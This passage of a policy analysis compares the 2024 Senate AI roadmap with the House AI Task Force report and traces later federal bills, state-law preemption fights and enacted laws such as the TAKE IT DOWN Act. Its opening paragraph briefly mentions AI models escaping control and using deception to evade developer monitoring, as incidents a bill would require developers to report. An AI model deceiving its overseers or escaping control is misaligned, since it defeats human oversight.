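The bill also covers "critical safety incidents", which include theft of a model's weights, loss of control over a model, and a model's use of deception to get around its developer's monitoring. Developers would have to report serious incidents. The escape that Houchin described would probably count as a loss of control. The legislative tracking site PolicyRisk lists civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, and up to $10 million for defying an emergency order.

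Obernolte's bill keeps part of the House report's reasoning. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information available elsewhere in substantially similar form, which is close to the marginal risk test. The bill improves on that test by requiring the other source to be something "other than a foundation model", its term for a broadly trained, general-purpose AI model. A developer could not defend its model by saying that a rival's model gives the same dangerous answer, which largely removes the problem of the rising baseline. The bill also does not forbid open models. It lists the release of weights as an example of a change that can call for a new assessment of catastrophic risk.

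In other respects the bill departs from the report. A company would have duties because of a "foreseeable" risk, before anyone had demonstrated harm, whether its models were open or closed. The Task Force's caveat that later systems might need different treatment left room for this, but its 2024 chapter on open models gave little hint of licensed inspectors. The bill is closer to the senators' idea of rules based on capabilities, with computation and money as proxies to decide whom the rules cover.

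Those proxies leave gaps. The bill would not cover the open model in the example if its developer had trained it with less computation, however much it helped a novice. A well-funded laboratory that sold almost nothing would avoid the heavier duties, which apply only to developers that meet both the revenue and the spending thresholds. The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds but not lower them, although better methods may well make smaller models more dangerous over time. The senators had wanted rules that could tighten or loosen with the latest research on capabilities.

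The sponsors see the bill's narrow coverage as a strength. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, said it applied to "the handful of companies" with the most powerful models and spared startups from red tape. According to the Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, called the situation "a four-alarm fire" and said the bill was imperfect, but he wanted something that could pass in the current Congress. As of September 2026, the bill, H.R. 9925, was still pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee and had also been referred to the Science Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*.

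## How much law each document asked for, and what followed

Neither 2024 document asked Congress for anything as broad as the FRONTIER Act, which would bind AI developers throughout the country. The four senators wanted committees to find proposals that both parties could support and pass them as separate bills. The House Task Force wanted Congress to rely on existing regulators, add laws gradually and expect to revise them.

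### The Senate's six bills

The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group offered its roadmap as a set of "areas of consensus" for the Senate to consider in that Congress or a later one. The roadmap cited by number six bills that senators had already introduced. One was the CREATE AI Act (S. 2714), the research computing bill, and the other five were modest.

| Bill | What the senators cited it for | How they put it |
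| --- | --- | --- |
| S. 4178, Future of AI Innovation Act | "Grand challenge" programs in science and engineering (section 202) | Fund programs "such as those described" |
| S. 4236, AI Grand Challenges Act | The same kind of program | The same |
| S. 2138, Workforce DATA Act | Official statistics on the jobs and skills that automation removes or creates, and an advisory board for the Labor Department | "Encouraged by" the bill |
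| S. 3050, AI Advancement Act | A search for gaps in the rules on AI in finance (section 3) | "Supports" the section |
| S. 2330, Small Business Technological Advancement Act | Letting small firms spend federally backed loans on software and cloud computing | Asks committees to clarify the loan rules |

None of these provisions would have limited what an AI company could build or sell. That fits a plan based on consensus, since few people oppose a study or a change in loan rules, but it makes the six bills a poor guide to how much regulation the senators were willing to support. The CREATE AI Act was the only bill the senators wrote of "passing".

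The Senate roadmap's firmer requests came without a bill. It supported "a strong comprehensive federal data privacy law" covering how much data companies collect, how they protect it, consumers' rights over it, and data brokers. It asked committees to write legislation ensuring that protections against child sexual abuse material cover AI-generated images. It also asked them to consider banning AI for social scoring, which means rating people by their behavior. In about ten places it asked for legislation without softening the request with "consider" or "may wish", on subjects from worker retraining to standards for AI in critical infrastructure.

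The senators also believed that existing consumer protection and civil rights laws should apply to AI. They wrote that an opaque automated system "may be unacceptable" where a law requires a clear understanding of how the system works. They said committees should look for gaps in those laws and fill them, if necessary with "case-by-case requirements on high-risk uses of AI".

### The House's seven principles

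The Task Force put a similar preference for existing law at the front of its report, among seven principles for later legislation:

- Identify whether an AI issue is new.
- Promote innovation.
- Protect against risks and harms.
- Empower the government with AI.
- Affirm sectoral regulation.
- Take an incremental approach.
- Keep humans at the center of AI policy.

Steptoe's *Summary of the Bipartisan House Task Force Report on Artificial Intelligence* says the House report's principles "transcend specific AI issues". Three of them largely determine how much law Congress would write.

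Under the principle on novelty, lawmakers should check whether AI has created a new problem or is only involved in an old one. If a bank's algorithm turns down applicants because of their race, fair-lending law already forbids it, and a new AI statute might only repeat the ban. Cheap voice cloning is a harder case because, although fraud has long been illegal, a criminal who can imitate anyone's grandchild over the phone can commit much more of it.

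Sectoral regulation leaves AI in each field to the existing regulator, such as the Food and Drug Administration for diagnostic software. Fox News' *House AI task force says 'unreasonable' to expect immediate congressional action* quotes the Task Force as wanting "a flexible sectoral regulatory framework". A medical regulator knows what a dangerous diagnosis looks like, but a general-purpose model may advise doctors, bankers and hackers, and each regulator sees only the use in its own field. The approach also needs capable regulators, and the Task Force recommended giving them the resources and knowledge to deal with AI.

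The Fox headline misreads the incremental principle. The Task Force wrote that it was unreasonable to expect Congress to pass a law that year that would be its last word on AI, not that immediate action was unreasonable. That could support legislating early and amending often. But the report also warns Congress against "undue burdens on developers in the absence of clear, demonstrable risk", a sentence quoted in Axios' *House unveils bipartisan AI report* (2024). Together, the two statements favor small laws on proven problems and give Congress a respectable reason to wait on everything else. NOTUS's *The Long-Awaited House AI Report Has Lots of Recommendations* described a bipartisan appetite for regulating the most dangerous uses, but predicted no quick action.

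### Whether the House went further

Kudrin and colleagues wrote on the legal site Lawfare that the House report "goes beyond" the roadmap. They called the roadmap "more of a starting point for further discussions" and noted that its critics had found few specific calls to action in it. The House report was meant as a starting point for policy in the next Congress.

The House report contains more detail. Its chapter on government use of AI recommends requiring agencies to disclose the data, software and models behind their systems. If privacy or national security prevents this, the agency should disclose how it collected the data and what methods it used. A congressional aide could turn that into a bill fairly quickly. Under the same chapter, the White House budget office would issue the policies and NIST would continue to give technical support.

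Other chapters are much less definite. The Task Force declined to recommend copyright legislation while so many lawsuits were undecided. It endorsed no specific bills, and its report mentions the CREATE AI Act but recommends only monitoring the pilot program "in preparation for a possible full-scale NAIRR", according to Axios.

The two documents overlap on several subjects, so it is possible to compare how much each asked Congress to do.

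| Subject | Senate roadmap | House report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Privacy | Supports a comprehensive federal law and lists what it should cover | Promote access to data in ways that protect privacy; keep privacy law general and technology-neutral |
| Sexual deepfakes | Supports "consideration of legislation" on intimate images shared without consent | Names them among the harms of synthetic content; calls for several responses, both technical and educational |
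| Use of a person's face or voice | Consider "whether there is a need for legislation" | Combat the harm, for example by letting people protect "identity-based rights" |
| Autonomous weapons | Assess whether to put Pentagon policy into law or require notifications | Give priority to oversight of AI that affects national security |

The senators made a stronger request on privacy than the Task Force did. The Task Force described the problem at greater length, including the burden that differing state laws place on small businesses, but it mainly advised on what kind of law to write. The Task Force went further on the use of a person's likeness, because the senators had not decided whether a law was needed. Neither document proposes much on autonomous weapons, though the senators named two things Congress could do.

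The senators usually addressed their recommendations to a committee, while the Task Force addressed its own to Congress, agencies and sometimes developers. None of the matched passages sets a deadline. The closest the senators came was elsewhere in the roadmap, where they encouraged companies to add protections against false AI-generated content before the November 2024 election.

Kudrin and colleagues are therefore right that the House report is the more developed analysis, but it does not ask for more legislation than the Senate roadmap. Their contrast rests partly on how each group described its own work, and those descriptions are similar. The senators hoped to "help lay the foundation" for understanding policy choices. The Task Force also described its report as a foundation and "only the first step".

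### Preemption of state laws

Preemption, in which a federal law displaces state laws on the same subject, is the clearest case of the House taking up a question that the senators avoided. The roadmap never mentions preempting state AI laws, even though the senators wanted a federal privacy law and preemption has long divided supporters of one. The American Privacy Rights Act, the main attempt that year, stalled in June 2024, a month after the roadmap came out, partly over preemption.

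The Task Force devoted a chapter to federal preemption of state law. As Kudrin and colleagues summarize it, Congress could require uniform rules, forbid state action for a period, or set floors and ceilings. A federal floor lets states add stricter rules, while a ceiling stops them from going further. The Task Force recognized that states can experiment and fit their laws to local needs. It recommended only that Congress commission a study of the federal and state laws that affect AI in different sectors.

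Five months later, without such a study, the House voted for one of the strongest options on that list. A budget bill that it passed by one vote in May 2025 would have barred states from enforcing most of their AI regulations for ten years. On July 1 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the provision, and all four senators who wrote the roadmap voted with the majority. They opposed this moratorium, but not necessarily preemption in general. This version was easy to reject because it would have blocked state rules for ten years without putting federal ones in their place.

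Republicans tried again that November to block states from enforcing their AI laws, according to *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025). The annual defense act, one bill that could have carried the provision, became law in December without it. Meanwhile, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. In a framework published in March 2026, the White House asked Congress to preempt the state AI laws it considered too burdensome.

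The Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released on June 4, 2026, was narrower. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would preempt state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. The preemption would expire after three years, and states could still regulate how people use and deploy AI.

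A document from Trahan's office names some of the state laws the bill would affect. The bill would preempt California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and part of a California law on watermarking. The frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", and state attorneys general could still enforce the standards. Roll Call found no distinction in the bill between federalizing a law and preempting it, although "federalized" suggests something milder.

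There is a reasonable argument for treating development separately, because a company can change how its chatbot behaves for users in one state but can't easily train a different model for each state. Unlike the 2025 moratorium, the draft also offered federal duties in exchange, including public safety frameworks and penalties of up to $1 million a day. The expiry date would pressure Congress to return to the subject.

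Opponents thought the draft offered too little in exchange for preempting state laws. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn the floor set by state laws into a federal ceiling. His group had already run advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked the draft's attention to catastrophic risk, but argued that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". He thought existing state laws did far more than the draft on child safety and consumer protection.

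Steinhauser's point is weaker if courts read the exemption for use and deployment as written, since many child safety rules would then survive. But the line between deployment and development isn't always clear. A state might forbid companies to offer children a chatbot that encourages self-harm. That law would regulate deployment, but a company that had to retrain its model to comply could argue that the state was regulating development. Some safety groups told Roll Call that the provision would reach further than its wording suggested.

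The draft had three Democratic sponsors, but other House Democrats rejected it within hours, and labor unions and consumer advocates also objected, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The narrower FRONTIER Act followed in July.

Carson's objection is strongest where the federal replacement is missing or weaker than the state rule. For the frontier safety laws, the draft at least offered a similar federal rule. The study the Task Force recommended would have helped, because it could have shown Congress which state rules a federal standard would replace and which it would remove without a replacement.

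### What became law

None of the six bills in the roadmap became law before the 118th Congress ended in January 2025. The Senate Commerce Committee approved at least two, the CREATE AI Act and the Future of AI Innovation Act, in July 2024, but the full Senate passed neither. This was a poor result for a plan meant to choose proposals that could pass. Agreement in principle was evidently not enough to get floor time in an election year.

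Congress later enacted some measures that match the documents. One is the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which the House passed 409–2 and which became law in May 2025. The act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires online platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The Senate roadmap had supported considering such a law, and the Task Force report had expressed concern about deepfakes.

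The House report deserves little credit for the bill, though. Senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, neither of them in the working group, introduced it in June 2024, and the Senate first passed it that December, two weeks before the House report came out. The roadmap came out a month before the bill, so the working group could have influenced it. But Cruz and Klobuchar also had a simpler reason to act. Some teenage girls whose classmates had used AI to make fake nude pictures of them were asking Congress for help, along with their parents. The bill would probably have existed without either document.

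The yearly defense acts match the roadmap more closely. The fiscal 2025 act requires regular reports to Congress on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, much like the notifications the senators had suggested. The fiscal 2026 act requires the Pentagon to set up a committee on advanced AI, including systems that might lead to artificial general intelligence, a subject the senators had asked committees to study. Rounds sits on the Armed Services Committee, which makes it plausible that the roadmap influenced these provisions. But Congress had begun asking for notice of changes to the Pentagon's autonomous weapons policy before the roadmap existed, in the fiscal 2024 act.

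A permitting law of December 3, 2026 matches the two documents less closely. Both discussed AI's growing demand for electricity, and faster permits can help meet it. But members of both parties had wanted permitting reform for years, for pipelines and power lines as well as data centers.

Some of the recommendations overlap with the laws, mostly where Congress already had a strong reason to act or a bill it had to pass anyway. Stronger evidence of influence would be a sponsor crediting one of the documents or a bill copying an unusual recommendation. Obernolte's later bills are the best candidates for such evidence because they cover the Task Force's subjects, but none had become law by early December 2026.

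Members had introduced dozens of AI bills in both chambers by September 2026, according to Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*. The trade publication Broadband Breakfast counted 11 that had cleared House committees but not reached the floor. Whether such bills get a floor vote depends more on the House's leaders, who control the schedule, than on the committees. The Task Force's links to the committees could therefore help a bill clear committee but could not secure a floor vote.

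That month a group of House Democrats asked Speaker Johnson to delay a recess until lawmakers had passed AI safeguards. The recess was due to last until early November. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* reported that they conceded "reasonable minds may disagree" about how to regulate AI, but not about the need for Congress to act. McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, found that members were more willing to regulate than before but had no quick way to do it.

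Any bill unfinished when the 119th Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse, as the six Senate bills did. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections and will then control the committees and the schedule. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to continue but thinks the new Congress could produce a federal standard and tougher oversight.
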